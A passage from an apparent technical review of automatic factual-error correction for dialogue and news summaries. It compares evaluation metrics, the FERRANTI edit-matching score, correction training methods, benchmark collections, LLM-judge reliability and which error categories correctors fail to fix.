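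| Metric | SAMSum: rose / same / fell | DialogSum: rose / same / fell |
|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 4% / 93% / 3% | 4% / 91% / 5% |
| DAE | 2% / 97% / 2% | 4% / 93% / 3% |
| QuestEval | 30% / 23% / 47% | 34% / 31% / 34% |
| BARTScore | 25% / 53% / 22% | 21% / 57% / 22% |

None of the four metrics passes. FactCC and DAE label each sentence correct or incorrect, and a summary's score is the share of its sentences labeled correct, so the score changes only when a sentence's label does, which rarely happened. On average, FactCC labeled about 86% of the sentences in a faulty SAMSum draft incorrect, both before and after correction. FactCC was trained on news sentences, and chats may be too different for it to be useful. QuestEval's score changed more often, but on SAMSum it moved in the wrong direction more often than in the right one. BARTScore produced many ties, which is odd because two different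 texts should almost never get exactly the same probability. Rounding may explain them.

The metrics detect corrections better in news summaries. *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (Liu, Deb and colleagues, 2022) introduced DeFacto, a collection of corrected news summaries. Crowd workers checked 2,561 XSum summaries generated by PEGASUS, found errors in 1,821 and corrected those with minimal edits. Their corrections raised the average DAE score of the faulty summaries in the test set from 0.704 to 0.905. Most errors were unsupported details, which the workers usually removed, and a metric can probably detect a removal more easily than a change from "will" to "might".

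Even on news, a system can score high without correcting the draft. Liu and colleagues trained T0pp, an 11-billion-parameter model, on the human corrections and compared it with GPT-3.5, which received only a prompt. They used ROUGE-1 to measure how many words each output shared with the human correction.

| Faulty XSum summaries | DAE | ROUGE-1 against the human correction |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | 0.704 | 75.98 |
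| Corrected by hand | 0.905 | 100 |
| Corrected by T0pp | 0.835 | 77.04 |
| Corrected by GPT-3.5 | 0.892 | 36.75 |

GPT-3.5 scored almost as well as a person on DAE. But its summaries shared far fewer words with the human corrections than the unedited drafts did, so it had mostly written new summaries, as Gao and colleagues warned could happen.

The ROUGE column is also a weak measure of correction, because a faulty draft already scores 76 when most of its words are right. T0pp gained only one point over leaving the draft unchanged. Comparing with reference summaries would be worse. Correcting the drafts by hand lowered their ROUGE-1 score against the references from 48.01 to 40.30, probably because drafts and references on XSum share some of the same errors.

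### Comparing edits instead of whole texts

Gao and colleagues therefore compare only the changes. Their program, FERRANTI, builds on ERRANT, a tool for scoring grammar correction, and works in three steps.

1. **Alignment.** FERRANTI lines up the draft with the human correction, word by word, and extracts the places where they differ. It does the same for the draft and the corrector's output. It merges neighboring changes, so removing "from Leeds" counts as one edit.
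2. **Classification.** It sorts the edits by form into missing words to add, wrong words to replace and unnecessary words to delete. Rules based on parts of speech and grammar also sort them by content, for instance into numbers or links between statements. Changing "500" to "400" is a replacement of a number.
3. **Comparison.** An edit that appears in both sets is a match. An edit that only the corrector made counts as wrong, and one that only the annotator made counts as missed.

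Precision *P* is the share of the corrector's edits that match, and recall *R* is the share of the reference edits that the corrector found. FERRANTI combines them in a score called F0.5:

F0.5 = (1 + 0.5²) · *P* · *R* / (0.5² · *P* + *R*)

F0.5 gives precision more weight than recall, unlike the more familiar F1, which weights them equally. Gao and colleagues chose F0.5 to penalize over-correction, which means changing something that was already right.

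The reference correction of the draft about Ana and Ben has five edits. Suppose a corrector rightly changes "500" to "400", wrongly moves the boxes from Friday to Monday, and misses the other four errors.

*P* = 1/2 = 0.5

*R* = 1/5 = 0.2

F0.5 = 1.25 · 0.5 · 0.2 / (0.25 · 0.5 + 0.2) ≈ 0.38

Without the change to Monday, the score would be 0.56. A corrector that returned the draft unchanged would score zero, since it would make none of the reference edits. In practice, FERRANTI adds up the edits across the whole test set before it calculates the score. The test set includes drafts without errors, and any edit to one of these counts as wrong.

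### Five ways to train a corrector

Gao and colleagues used this score to compare five ways of training the same three base models. For each dataset, they had 1,200 human-checked summaries for training and 400 for testing. They also generated 40,451 synthetic examples from SAMSum and 35,174 from DialogSum, using the swapping rules of Cao and colleagues. To test the effect of a wrong training target, they trained some models to turn the draft into the dataset's reference summary. The table gives F0.5 out of 100.

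| Training data | SAMSum: BART | PEGASUS | T5 | DialogSum: BART | PEGASUS | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic errors | 4.15 | 9.48 | 8.89 | 4.24 | 10.25 | 7.89 |
| Human corrections | 5.63 | 2.15 | 4.72 | 2.43 | 4.58 | 2.98 |
| Synthetic errors, then human corrections | 13.01 | 10.82 | 15.69 | 2.31 | 3.50 | 8.33 |
| Reference summaries | 2.54 | 1.99 | 3.74 | 1.76 | 1.98 | 2.50 |
| Synthetic errors, then reference summaries | 2.33 | 4.18 | 4.57 | 1.66 | 1.87 | 4.12 |

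On SAMSum, all three models did best with synthetic errors followed by human corrections. On DialogSum, the human corrections helped T5 slightly and made BART and PEGASUS worse. Human corrections alone did poorly, but there were only 1,200 of them, and most of those summaries needed no change.

All the scores are low. The best SAMSum system, T5 with both kinds of data, matched 15 of the 262 reference edits and made 39 edits that matched none of them. The best DialogSum system, PEGASUS with synthetic errors, matched 15 of 456. With so few matches, a handful of edits can change the ranking, so the smaller differences in the table are weak evidence of which system is better.

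Scoring each form of edit separately shows which kinds a system can make, which a rise or fall in FactCC would not reveal. The best SAMSum system matched 11 of 164 replacements and 4 of 55 deletions, but none of the 43 additions. CCGS, which only swaps phrases, scored zero for additions and deletions and at most 1.91 overall. The deletion rules from *FactPEGASUS* scored only for deletions, with a score of at most 2.98.

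Training on reference summaries led the models to rewrite the drafts. On SAMSum, BART trained this way made 870 edits to 400 drafts, and 851 of them matched nothing. Yet in 18 of 24 comparisons across four factuality metrics, three models and two datasets, the highest score went to a model whose training ended with reference summaries. Nobody checked these rewritten summaries by hand, so some may have been more factual. But they were not corrections of the drafts, and anyone relying on the metrics would have picked the systems that preserved the least of the drafts.

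The ranking also depends on the choice of F0.5. After training on synthetic errors and then reference summaries, T5 matched 28 SAMSum edits, nearly twice as many as the best system, but it also made 672 unmatched ones. Under the F2 score, which weights recall more than precision, this T5 would lead 8.0 to 6.8. F0.5 suits a corrector whose output goes straight to readers. An editor who reviews every proposed change might accept more false alarms, but probably not 24 for every match.

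### When there is more than one right repair

FERRANTI compares each output with a single human correction, but a summary can often be corrected in several good ways. If a corrector deletes "500" instead of changing it to "400", the summary no longer contradicts the dialogue, but FERRANTI would count the deletion as a wrong edit and the replacement as a missed one. It would also count both errors if the corrector wrote "anxious" where the reference has "nervous". Gao and colleagues partly accept this point. They let annotators write corrections freely, and they concede that several reference corrections per summary might have been better.

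People correct the same draft differently. Liu and colleagues had three crowd workers annotate each of 100 DeFacto examples. The average ROUGE-1 between their corrected summaries was 71.77, slightly lower than the overlap between corrections and drafts in the whole dataset. The workers' agreement on whether there was anything to correct was 0.53 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Their agreement on whether a summary misrepresented something in the article was only 0.19.

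Liu and colleagues also trained a model to write editing instructions and asked people to rate 100 of them. The raters found 39% fully useful for correcting the error, but only 24% equivalent to the instruction a human had written. Accepting only instructions equivalent to the human one would therefore have excluded some useful ones.

Reference corrections can also be wrong. In one example from Gao and colleagues' annotator instructions, Dave asks Sam whether Nicky is still at Sam's place, since her phone is off, and Sam answers that she has just left. The draft summary says Nicky left her phone at Dave's place. The example correction is "Nicky just left Dave's place", but the place is Sam's. A corrector that wrote "Nicky just left Sam's place" would be right, but FERRANTI would give it no credit.

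Annotators miss errors too. When Peisakhovsky and colleagues rechecked part of DeFacto, with people reviewing possible errors suggested by a language model, the number of known errors rose from 1,627 to 2,131. Under the old annotations, a corrector would have lost points for repairing any of the 504 newly found errors.

FERRANTI's precision figures are therefore probably too low, but valid alternative corrections can't explain the low recall. The best SAMSum system made 54 edits, while the annotators made 262. Even if all 54 were good repairs, most of the errors remained uncorrected.

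### Other collections with known corrections

Human corrections are expensive, so few collections of them exist. Some researchers use a cheaper method: they insert the errors themselves, so they already know the right answer.

For *Exploring the Factual Consistency in Dialogue Comprehension of Large Language Models*, She, Huang and colleagues (2023) had five language models, including ChatGPT, summarize 150 SAMSum dialogues. Annotators corrected the faulty summaries with as few edits as possible. Together with corrected summaries from older systems, this gave 446 examples, each with a dialogue, a faulty summary and its correction. Errors appeared in 16% of ChatGPT's summaries and 40% of those from Alpaca, the weakest model.

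They also wrote 1,484 questions about these errors, each with a right answer and the answer implied by the faulty summary, and used them to test how well models understand dialogue. In one dialogue, Boris isn't home and says he will tell Brian to bring in the clothes, and the question is who will bring them in. Such questions could also test a corrector without prescribing its wording, because any correct repair of that summary should lead to the answer "Brian".

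*LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (2023) presents *SummEdits*, a benchmark built by making small edits to summaries that people have confirmed as correct. Annotators then judge whether each edited summary is still consistent with the source, and they removed about 6% as borderline. When an edit introduces an error, the unedited summary can serve as the reference correction. Adding a new subject area cost about $300, compared with an estimated $6,000 for more conventional annotation.

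Thorat, Laban and Wu (2024), in *SummExecEdit*, found that language models asked to insert an error by rewriting a whole summary tend to make several obvious changes. They instead had GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus choose one phrase and supply a false replacement. They then discarded simple swaps of dates, numbers and opposites, which left 2,121 faulty summaries.

| Collection | Faulty summaries | Who made the errors | Where the correct version comes from |
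|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 1,666, dialogue | Four summarizers | Human correction |
| DeFacto | 1,821, news | PEGASUS | Human correction |
| DIAC-Sum (She and colleagues) | 446, dialogue | Language models and older summarizers | Human correction |
| SummExecEdit | 2,121, ten subject areas | Two language models, on request | The original summary |

SummExecEdit records exactly which phrase was replaced to create each error, so undoing the replacement is a perfect minimal correction. However, the SummExecEdit paper uses the benchmark to test detection and explanation, not correction. As with training data, inserted errors are also usually easier for models to detect than real ones.

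### What newer studies use instead

Recent studies of correctors mostly combine several automatic scores with a small human check. *Correcting Hallucinations in News Summaries* (Vladika, Soydemir and Matthes, 2025) tested two correctors, CoVe and RARR, on 819 news summaries from SummEdits. Both prompt a language model to write questions about the summary, answer them from web search results and revise the summary. Only RARR's prompt includes examples of small edits.

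One draft summary said that the James Webb Space Telescope had captured an "old" image that allowed "biologists" to look into the distant universe. The correct words were "new" and "astronomers". CoVe found the error about biologists, but it replaced the summary of the article with a short explanation of the telescope's purpose, including that the telescope is not designed for biological observations.

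Vladika and colleagues compared each output with the original correct summary using edit distance, similarity of meaning, an entailment model that estimates whether one text follows from or contradicts another, and G-Eval, in which a language model grades the text according to written criteria. Edit distance showed CoVe's rewriting most clearly. Even with the original article as evidence, CoVe's output had a distance of 0.49 from the correct summary on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.21 for RARR.

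Similarity of meaning is a poor test for small factual errors. When Xie and Ni scored 100 SummEdits summaries this way, the faulty ones averaged 93 out of 100 before any correction and the correct ones averaged 94. The entailment model separated them well, with an average contradiction score of 72 for faulty summaries and 2 for correct ones. But the model had the correct version to compare them with, which a user correcting a new summary would not have.

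Xie and Ni's results also show why a test should include the uncorrected drafts. The drafts had a G-Eval factuality score of 81 before correction and 82 after correction by their system, MECV. Xie and Ni also report a score of 60 for RARR with the search engine Bing, but that figure came from Vladika and colleagues, who used more summaries and their own grading prompts. The 22-point gap between MECV and RARR is therefore probably due more to differences between the two evaluations than to the correctors. In addition, the same model, Qwen-Plus, wrote MECV's corrections and graded its output.

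### Can language models judge a correction?

Vladika and colleagues recommend G-Eval where human ratings are too expensive. They asked 25 people to rate corrected summaries, and the correlation between those ratings and G-Eval's was 0.87, where 1 would be perfect. That is high, but the test covered only ten news items. They also noticed that G-Eval's grades for relevance and overall quality tended to be higher for longer, more detailed summaries. CoVe produced much longer texts when it used Llama 3.1 as its language model, and its overall grade rose while its factuality grade fell sharply.

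The usual test compares a judge's verdicts before and after correction, so a judge that gives different answers to the same question is a particular problem. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, had three open models decide whether summaries were consistent with their sources, running each model three times with the same prompt. They used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how well each model agreed with itself, where 0.8 is the usual threshold for good agreement, and balanced accuracy to measure how well it agreed with human labels.

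| Judge | Agreement with itself | Balanced accuracy, one run | Majority of three runs | Randomness switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled | 0.63 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

The verdicts of a judge like Llama 3.1 can vary randomly between runs, so a summary could go from "inconsistent" to "consistent" without being edited. Turning off the randomness makes the verdicts repeatable but no more accurate. Taking the majority verdict of three runs helps a little.

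Grades on a scale have similar problems. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four models, including GPT-4o mini, grade 240 news summaries from 1 to 5. For each model, they calculated how wide a range of grades had to be to include the human grade at least 90% of the time. For factual consistency, the range covered between 4.5 and 5.0 of the five possible grades on average, so it excluded almost nothing. For relevance, it covered about three grades. The worst tenth of a model's grades determines the width, so a model can be close to the human grade most of the time and still get a wide range.

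The models' pairwise comparisons of summaries were also inconsistent. For between a third and two thirds of the articles, depending on the model and the quality being judged, the model at least once rated summary A above B, B above C and C above A. These were small or medium-sized models, mostly from 2024, and stronger ones may do better.

Averages over many summaries are more stable than judgments of single ones. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) ranks 28 models on 8,400 summaries, and the ranking stayed much the same when two other language models were used as judges. Yet on a sample of 120 human-annotated summaries, GPT-4o checked facts with a balanced accuracy of only 77.4%. A judge of that quality can help compare two correctors over thousands of summaries if it makes similar mistakes on both, but it is much less useful for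 deciding whether a single correction worked.

Language models grade much more accurately when they have a correct answer to compare with. Thorat and colleagues asked GPT-4o to grade explanations of factual errors as correct, partly correct or wrong. Its balanced accuracy was 53% when it saw the source, the faulty summary and the explanation, compared with 33% for random guessing. Accuracy rose to 79% when they replaced the source with the original correct summary, and to 81% when they gave it only a reference explanation alongside the one being graded. If the same holds for corrections, human reference corrections would be worth collecting even for studies that use a language model for grading. A model could also accept "anxious" where the reference has "nervous", which FERRANTI cannot do.

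## Which factual errors are hardest to correct, and why?

The best SAMSum corrector that Gao and colleagues tested made 15 of the 262 edits that their human annotators made. Seven corrected a wrong person or thing, five fixed a pronoun or similar reference, and three changed a verb. It made none of the 38 edits that dealt with adjectives, numbers, negations, circumstances, degrees of certainty or links between statements.

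FERRANTI, their scoring program, sorts edits by content into 11 categories. For each category, the table gives an example, the number of edits the annotators made to the test summaries, and the best F0.5 (out of 100) that any of 18 correctors reached. The 18 combine three base models (BART, PEGASUS and T5) with three sources of synthetic errors (Cao and colleagues' swapping rules and two versions of infilling), each with and without further training on human corrections. A dash means there was nothing to correct.

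| Category | Example | SAMSum edits | Best F0.5 | DialogSum edits | Best F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Laura → Paul | 104 | 16.83 | 169 | 16.33 |
| Verb | lent → gave | 81 | 14.29 | 229 | 4.15 |
| Coreference | her → Ann | 39 | 25.32 | 29 | 12.20 |
| Circumstance | after → during | 14 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Negation | will → won't | 7 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Attribute | proud → happy | 6 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
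| Link | but → because | 6 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Number | 15 → 30 | 4 | 50.00 | 0 | – |
| Modality | is → may be | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Tense | is → was | 0 | – | 0 | – |
| Other | ", so she" → ". She" | 0 | – | 3 | 45.45 |

No category of error is easy to correct. The score of 50.00 for numbers comes from a corrector that fixed two of four wrong numbers and made two wrong edits. The best coreference score reflects four of 39 edits, and the best object score on SAMSum reflects seven of 104.

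The correctors that only swap or delete phrases cover even less. Gao and colleagues ran CCGS three times on each dataset, with a different base model each time. It matched seven edits in total, all in the object category. The deletion rules from *FactPEGASUS*, also run three times on each dataset, matched 15, all but one in that category.

### How much do the zeros prove?

A zero in a small category is weak evidence that its errors are harder to correct. The best SAMSum corrector made 5.7% of the human edits overall. If link errors were no harder for it than other errors, it would miss all six about 70% of the time. On the same assumption, it would miss all 34 edits in the five categories with zeros about 13% of the time.

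Pooling the results of all 18 correctors gives stronger evidence. SAMSum required 262 edits, so the correctors had 4,716 chances to match one, and they matched 117 (2.5%). At that rate, they should have matched about 15 edits in the five categories, but they matched none. On DialogSum, the same calculation predicts about seven matches, and again there were none. The correctors shared test summaries and much of their training data, so their failures are not independent, but chance alone is unlikely to explain them.

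The 18 correctors made 822 edits on SAMSum, and FERRANTI classified none of them as changes to modality, negation or links. It classified 15 as attribute edits and 23 as circumstance edits, but none of these matched a human edit.

Gao and colleagues argue that the training errors matter as well as rarity. Their example is number errors, which are as rare as most of the categories with zeros. The swapping rules create number errors, and four of the six correctors trained with those rules fixed at least one wrong number, while none of the 12 trained on infilling did. This evidence is only suggestive because the test set has just four wrong numbers, but it fits what each method trains correctors to fix.

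Human corrections could have filled the gaps, but they contain few examples of the rare errors. If the 1,200 SAMSum training summaries have errors at the same rates as the 400 test summaries, they contain about 240 verb corrections, 18 link corrections, 18 attribute corrections and three modality corrections.

Training on reference summaries produced a few matches in the empty categories. On SAMSum, one such T5 model fixed one of the seven negation errors. On DialogSum, a PEGASUS model fixed one of the two modality errors. But the T5 model made 700 edits and the PEGASUS model 1,150, so they may have fixed these errors by rewriting nearly everything. The only matching link edit in any experiment came from the *FactPEGASUS* deletion rules, which made ten wrong link edits in the same run.

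### Verbs

The rare categories have the lowest scores, but the correctors missed far more verb errors. On DialogSum, verbs account for half of the human edits, and no corrector matched more than two of these 229 verb edits. On SAMSum, no corrector matched more than four of 81.

The corrector with the best verb score on DialogSum made only three verb edits, so it left nearly every wrong verb unchanged. Strict scoring therefore explains little of the low verb scores here, even though under FERRANTI a correction must match the annotator's exact wording and verbs often have several good replacements.

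An example from the annotators' instructions shows why a verb can be harder to replace than a name. Will asks Emma what she wants for dinner, and she tells him not to worry about cooking because she isn't hungry. The draft summary says that Emma doesn't want to cook dinner. The annotator changed this to "Emma is not hungry tonight". Nearly all the draft's words come from the conversation, but together they make a different claim, and the correction replaces most of the sentence.

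The swapping rules never alter verbs, but infilling does. Yet on SAMSum, correctors trained only on synthetic errors matched at most one verb edit each, whichever method produced the errors. Human corrections raised the total for the nine pairs of base model and error source from five matched verb edits to 22. This improvement did not carry over to DialogSum, where the total fell from eight to six.

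### Corrections that add words

Additions make up 43 of the 262 human edits on SAMSum and 55 of the 456 on DialogSum. In one addition, the annotator completes the name in the draft, changing "with Ms." to "with Ms. Blair".

On SAMSum, 17 of the 18 correctors matched no additions and the other matched one. On DialogSum, five correctors matched one or two each and the rest matched none. Three of those five had trained only on errors from the swapping rules, and after further training on human corrections they matched none. Gao and colleagues conclude that additions are difficult for models to learn from human corrections.

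The annotators' instructions may be partly responsible, since they put substitution first and deletion second. The synthetic data has a similar bias. Reversing a swap of one phrase for another seldom requires the model to add anything, unless a short name has replaced a longer one. Lee, Lim and colleagues' training data is an exception because it includes summaries with a speaker removed.

Missing words are also hard to locate. Suppose Ben had offered to bring half of the boxes and the draft left out "half of". Every word in the draft would still have a basis in the dialogue, so a corrector that looks for suspicious words would find nothing to mark. SpanFact would have no blank to fill, and a deletion rule could only shorten the sentence.

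### Which kinds of error do detectors find?

A corrector can't fix an error that it or its detector misses. *Annotating and Detecting Fine-grained Factual Errors for Dialogue Summarization* (Zhu, Qi and Lau, 2023) measured how well detectors find each kind of error. Its dataset, DiaSumFact, contains 475 summaries of meetings and SAMSum chats, with labels for each of the 1,340 sentences.

People also find it difficult to sort these errors by type. Twelve postgraduate students worked in pairs, labeling the sentences separately before resolving their differences. Their agreement on whether a sentence had an error ranged from 0.39 to 0.59 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. When they also had to agree on the type of error, the range fell to 0.25 to 0.44. Scores by category are therefore less certain than overall scores.

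The table gives F1 scores from 0 to 1 for four detectors. The entity column includes attribute errors.

| Detector | Entity | Verb | Circumstance | Coreference | Other, including links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| DAE | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| BertMulti | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| EnDeRanker with T5 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.00 |

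The gaps come from how the detectors work. QAFactEval checks a summary using questions about its names and noun phrases, so it doesn't test whether the verbs are right. BertMulti is a classifier that Zhu and colleagues trained on synthetic errors. It had an accuracy of 0.98 on new synthetic errors but did poorly on real ones, much like the detectors that Goyal and Durrett tested on news.

EnDeRanker, their other detector, works much like CCGS. It takes a name, noun phrase or verb from the summary sentence and replaces it with each phrase of the same kind in the dialogue. A summarization model then scores every version by the average log probability of its words:

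score = (1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*wᵢ* | *w₁*, …, *wᵢ₋₁*, *x*)

Here *wᵢ* is word *i* of a sentence with *n* words, and *x* is the dialogue. If too many versions score higher than the original, EnDeRanker reports an error. In the draft about Ana and Ben, the version with "400" should score higher than the one with "500". EnDeRanker has no alternatives to try for "although" because it checks only names, noun phrases and verbs.

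Zhu and colleagues merged link errors into the "other" column because almost no detector could find them. DAE judges grammatical links, and the researchers assigned every kind that fitted none of their categories to "other", so DAE's result of 0.34 in that column is not evidence that it can find link errors.

These detectors date from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones such as FaithLens are much more accurate overall. But most of the correctors that Gao and colleagues tested come from the same period and line of research as these detectors, so both probably miss errors for the same reasons.

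### Attribute errors

The draft about Ana and Ben wrongly describes Ana as relaxed about the deposit, but the dialogue contains the word "nervous", which a corrector could copy. People often show a feeling without naming it. If Ana had written that she hadn't slept since she paid and kept checking her messages, the corrector would have to infer "nervous", and "worried" or "anxious" would be just as accurate. An adjective in a summary often summarizes several lines of a conversation, while a name or an amount usually appears in a single place.

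A corrector could not have learned this from the swapping rules, but it might have learned some of it from infilling, because the phrases that Balachandran and colleagues blank out can include adjectives. If the program blanked out "is nervous about", the language model might fill in "is happy about", which is the kind of example a corrector needs. This is an inference from the method, and nobody counted how many such examples the training data contained.

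Correctors trained on infilling may have learned that adjectives can be wrong without learning how to fix them. The attempted edits on SAMSum support this a little, since these correctors made 13 of the 15 attribute edits but were only two thirds of the correctors.

### Modality errors

In the dialogue, the landlord *might* let Ana and Ben keep the dog, but in the draft he *will*. Although the correction changes only one word, whether they can safely sign the lease depends on it.

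To correct an overstated claim, a corrector has to judge how strongly someone committed to something. This is simple when the source says "might". If Ana had instead reported that the landlord "didn't seem to mind dogs", then "might", "will probably" and "seems willing to" would all be defensible, but "will" would still be too strong. The corrector also has to decide whose uncertainty it is. The landlord may have promised nothing, or he may have said yes but Ana doesn't trust him.

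A summary can include a hedge and still be wrong about what is uncertain. *TOFUEVAL* (Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a summary saying that a judge "has allowed" thousands of students who had not passed "to potentially graduate". According to the source, the ruling *could* allow them to graduate, so the hedge should apply to "allowed" rather than "graduate".

The swapping rules can't produce modality errors. Infilling can in principle, because a relation may include its auxiliary verb, so if "might let" is blanked out, "will let" is a natural suggestion. But other suggestions would be acceptable alternatives, and treating them as errors would teach a corrector to over-correct. This explanation is also an inference. In the reported results, none of the 18 correctors changed a modal verb on SAMSum, and the few that did on DialogSum made six such edits, all wrong.

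The test sets contain only three modality errors in total, too few to estimate how often a better corrector would succeed. There may be so few because summarizers of the time rarely made these errors in short chats. Annotators may also have missed some, since "will" in place of "might" is easy to overlook in a casual conversation.

### Negation and tense

The draft has no error of either kind, but a small change could introduce one. "Ben won't bring the boxes on Friday" reverses the meaning, and "Ana will pay a 400 deposit on Monday" turns a payment she has made into one she still owes. The people, things and days remain correct in both sentences, so a check that compares names and numbers would miss both errors.

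Negation errors would have been the easiest category to cover with synthetic data. FactCC already had a rule that inserts negations, but Cao and colleagues did not use one for their corrector. Such a rule teaches a model to remove a false "not". To teach it to add a missing one, the program would also have to delete "not" from correct summaries. Infilling could produce both kinds of error whenever it blanks out a relation that contains the negation. All 18 correctors were trained without a negation rule, and none attempted a negation edit on SAMSum, so these possibilities are untested.

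The seven negation edits on SAMSum also understate how often a summary reverses what someone said. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, Lilly offers to pay for a night out, and Marshall replies that he wouldn't let a woman pay for him. The faulty summary says he accepted. Correcting "accepted" to "rejected" doesn't add a "not", so FERRANTI's rules, which go by parts of speech, would presumably count it as a verb edit.

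The results give no evidence about how hard tense errors are to correct, because neither test set contains a tense correction. The seven tense edits that the correctors made on SAMSum therefore counted as wrong automatically. Tense ought to matter in dialogue, because people use the present for the future ("I'm bringing the boxes on Friday") and writing a third-person summary requires working out which they mean.

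### Circumstances

Circumstances are the time, place and manner of an event. The zeros for circumstance errors are more surprising, because the swapping rules do change dates and place names. FERRANTI counts nouns mostly as objects and reserves the circumstance category mainly for adverbs and prepositional phrases, which may explain the zeros. Replacing "Friday" with "Monday" might count as an object edit, and replacing "before Friday" with "on Friday" as a circumstance edit. Training on swaps teaches a model to correct the day but not the preposition.

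Infilling doesn't address this gap well. Phrases such as "on Friday" often fall outside the subject, the relation and the object, so the program would blank them out only if its grammar analysis happened to include them in one of the three. Both points are inferences from how the two methods work.

The correctors attempted circumstance edits, 23 of them on SAMSum. An example in the annotators' instructions shows how such an edit can differ from those the correctors were trained on. Lenny asks Bob which trousers to buy, and the draft summary says that Lenny will buy a pair "for Bob". The annotator deleted "for Bob". Replacing Bob with another name, as the rules would suggest, could only produce another false statement.

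"From Leeds" in the draft about Ana and Ben has the same solution. A wrong place is easier to correct when the source contains the right one. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, the summary says Lucas is waiting at the train station, and the dialogue contains the correct place, the airport. QAFactEval, which can generate a question about where Lucas is waiting, was the only one of the four detectors to find more than a few circumstance errors.

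### Links between statements

According to the draft, Ben will bring the boxes on Friday, *although* the van is free. Both statements are true and the only error is in how "although" relates them, so a corrector that checks each statement separately will miss it.

Real link errors can read more smoothly than this one. In another of Zhu and colleagues' examples, Vanessa's flight has fallen through, and other flights are full because students are returning from their holidays. Lucas finds her a flight to New York at 9:45 p.m., and she says she'll book it. In the summary, she will book this flight "because students are returning from holidays". A reader has to connect four messages to see that the students are the reason the other flights are full. Changing the conjunction wouldn't quite repair the sentence, so the simplest correction is to delete the reason.

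A summary can also put events in the wrong order. In an example from Gao and colleagues' instructions, scientists develop a vaccine by sequencing the virus's DNA, identifying possible vaccines and then running clinical trials. The faulty summary says they complete the trials and *then* sequence the DNA. The steps are all correct, and replacing "then" with "after" would restore their order.

Neither of the usual training methods produces link errors. Cao and colleagues' rules don't change conjunctions, and infilling blanks out parts of a single statement, whereas a conjunction joins two. But a rule for conjunctions is easy to write, and Zhu and colleagues used one to train BertMulti, replacing causal words with ones that reverse the relation, such as "because" with "so". This is the closest thing to a test of whether swaps can teach a model about link errors. The result was discouraging, as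 BertMulti's F1 was 0.08 on the category that contains them.

Zhu and colleagues attribute BertMulti's poor results to the difference between synthetic and real errors. For links, the synthetic errors may be less plausible than the real ones. Changing "Ana is tired because she worked all night" to "Ana is tired so she worked all night" makes a sentence that sounds wrong even to someone who hasn't read the dialogue. A model could learn to spot such sentences without looking at the source. The sentence about Vanessa sounds reasonable, and only the dialogue shows that it is false. This explanation is a guess, but a simple test would be to train the model on the same swaps with the dialogue hidden.

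Link errors are a larger problem in summaries of longer conversations. Link and coreference errors together accounted for 11.3% of the faulty sentences in DiaSumFact's chat summaries and 24.0% in its meeting summaries. The meeting summaries had longer sentences with more causal relations, and the models copied pronouns from the transcripts without making clear whom the pronouns referred to. Gao and colleagues' results come from short chats, so they may understate how much it would matter for meetings that a corrector can't repair links.

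### FactEdit on three broad kinds of error

Balachandran and colleagues tested FactEdit on the three broad classes of error in FRANK, and their results are the closest to a breakdown by category for news. The table shows the approximate rise, in percentage points, in the share of summaries that DAE classified as consistent.

| Class | What it covers | CNN/DailyMail (BART) | XSum (BertS2S) |
|---|---|---|---|
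| Semantic frame | Wrong entity or wrong predicate | 8 | 13 |
| Discourse | Wrong pronoun, wrong order of sentences | 5 | 5 |
| Content verifiability | Unsupported details, unintelligible grammar | 8 | 2 |

FactEdit gained least on XSum's unsupported details, which Balachandran and colleagues acknowledge as a challenge. The reason may be that every synthetic error in its training data replaces a true phrase, so the right correction always puts another phrase in its place. An unsupported detail on XSum often has no true counterpart, and the corrector was seldom trained to leave a phrase out.

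Gains are smaller for discourse errors than for semantic frame errors, which is consistent with the dialogue results, but this comparison relies on DAE alone. The classes are also too broad to separate easy errors from hard ones, since the semantic frame class includes both wrong names and wrong verbs.

The XSum column is also hard to reconcile with FactEdit's overall result. The share of BertS2S summaries that DAE accepted rose by 34 points, almost three times the largest gain for any class. Correct summaries can't easily account for the difference, because nearly all XSum summaries in FRANK contain an error. Balachandran and colleagues don't discuss the difference.

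### Errors in summaries by large language models

FERRANTI sorts errors from summarizers of 2019 to 2021. Tang and colleagues studied 1,479 summaries that five larger models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, wrote about specific topics in interviews and council meetings. They asked professional linguists to explain every faulty sentence, then sorted the explanations into types. Some types are familiar, such as unsupported details and contradictions. The following examples show four of the less familiar types.

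| Type | Summary | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion stated as fact | Airlines have forfeited the right to regulate themselves | This is the opinion of one person, Trippler |
| Reasoning error | Three carmakers plan to cut 300,000 jobs in total | The planned cuts are 30,000, 30,000 and 40,000 |
| Mis-referencing | The current fleet is over budget and overdue | The fleet that will replace it is over budget and overdue |
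| Tense or modality error | A judge has allowed students to potentially graduate | The ruling could allow them to graduate |

Correcting an opinion stated as fact usually means adding words, such as "according to Trippler", and leaving the rest of the sentence unchanged. The older trained correctors hardly ever managed to add words. In the draft about Ana and Ben, even the corrected first sentence depends on Ana's account of what the landlord said, so a strict reader might want "Ana says" in front of it.

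Numbers are easy to correct only when the right one appears in the source. In the carmakers example, a corrector has to calculate the correct total, 100,000, from three separate figures. SpanFact and CCGS could only copy one of those figures, which would introduce a different error.

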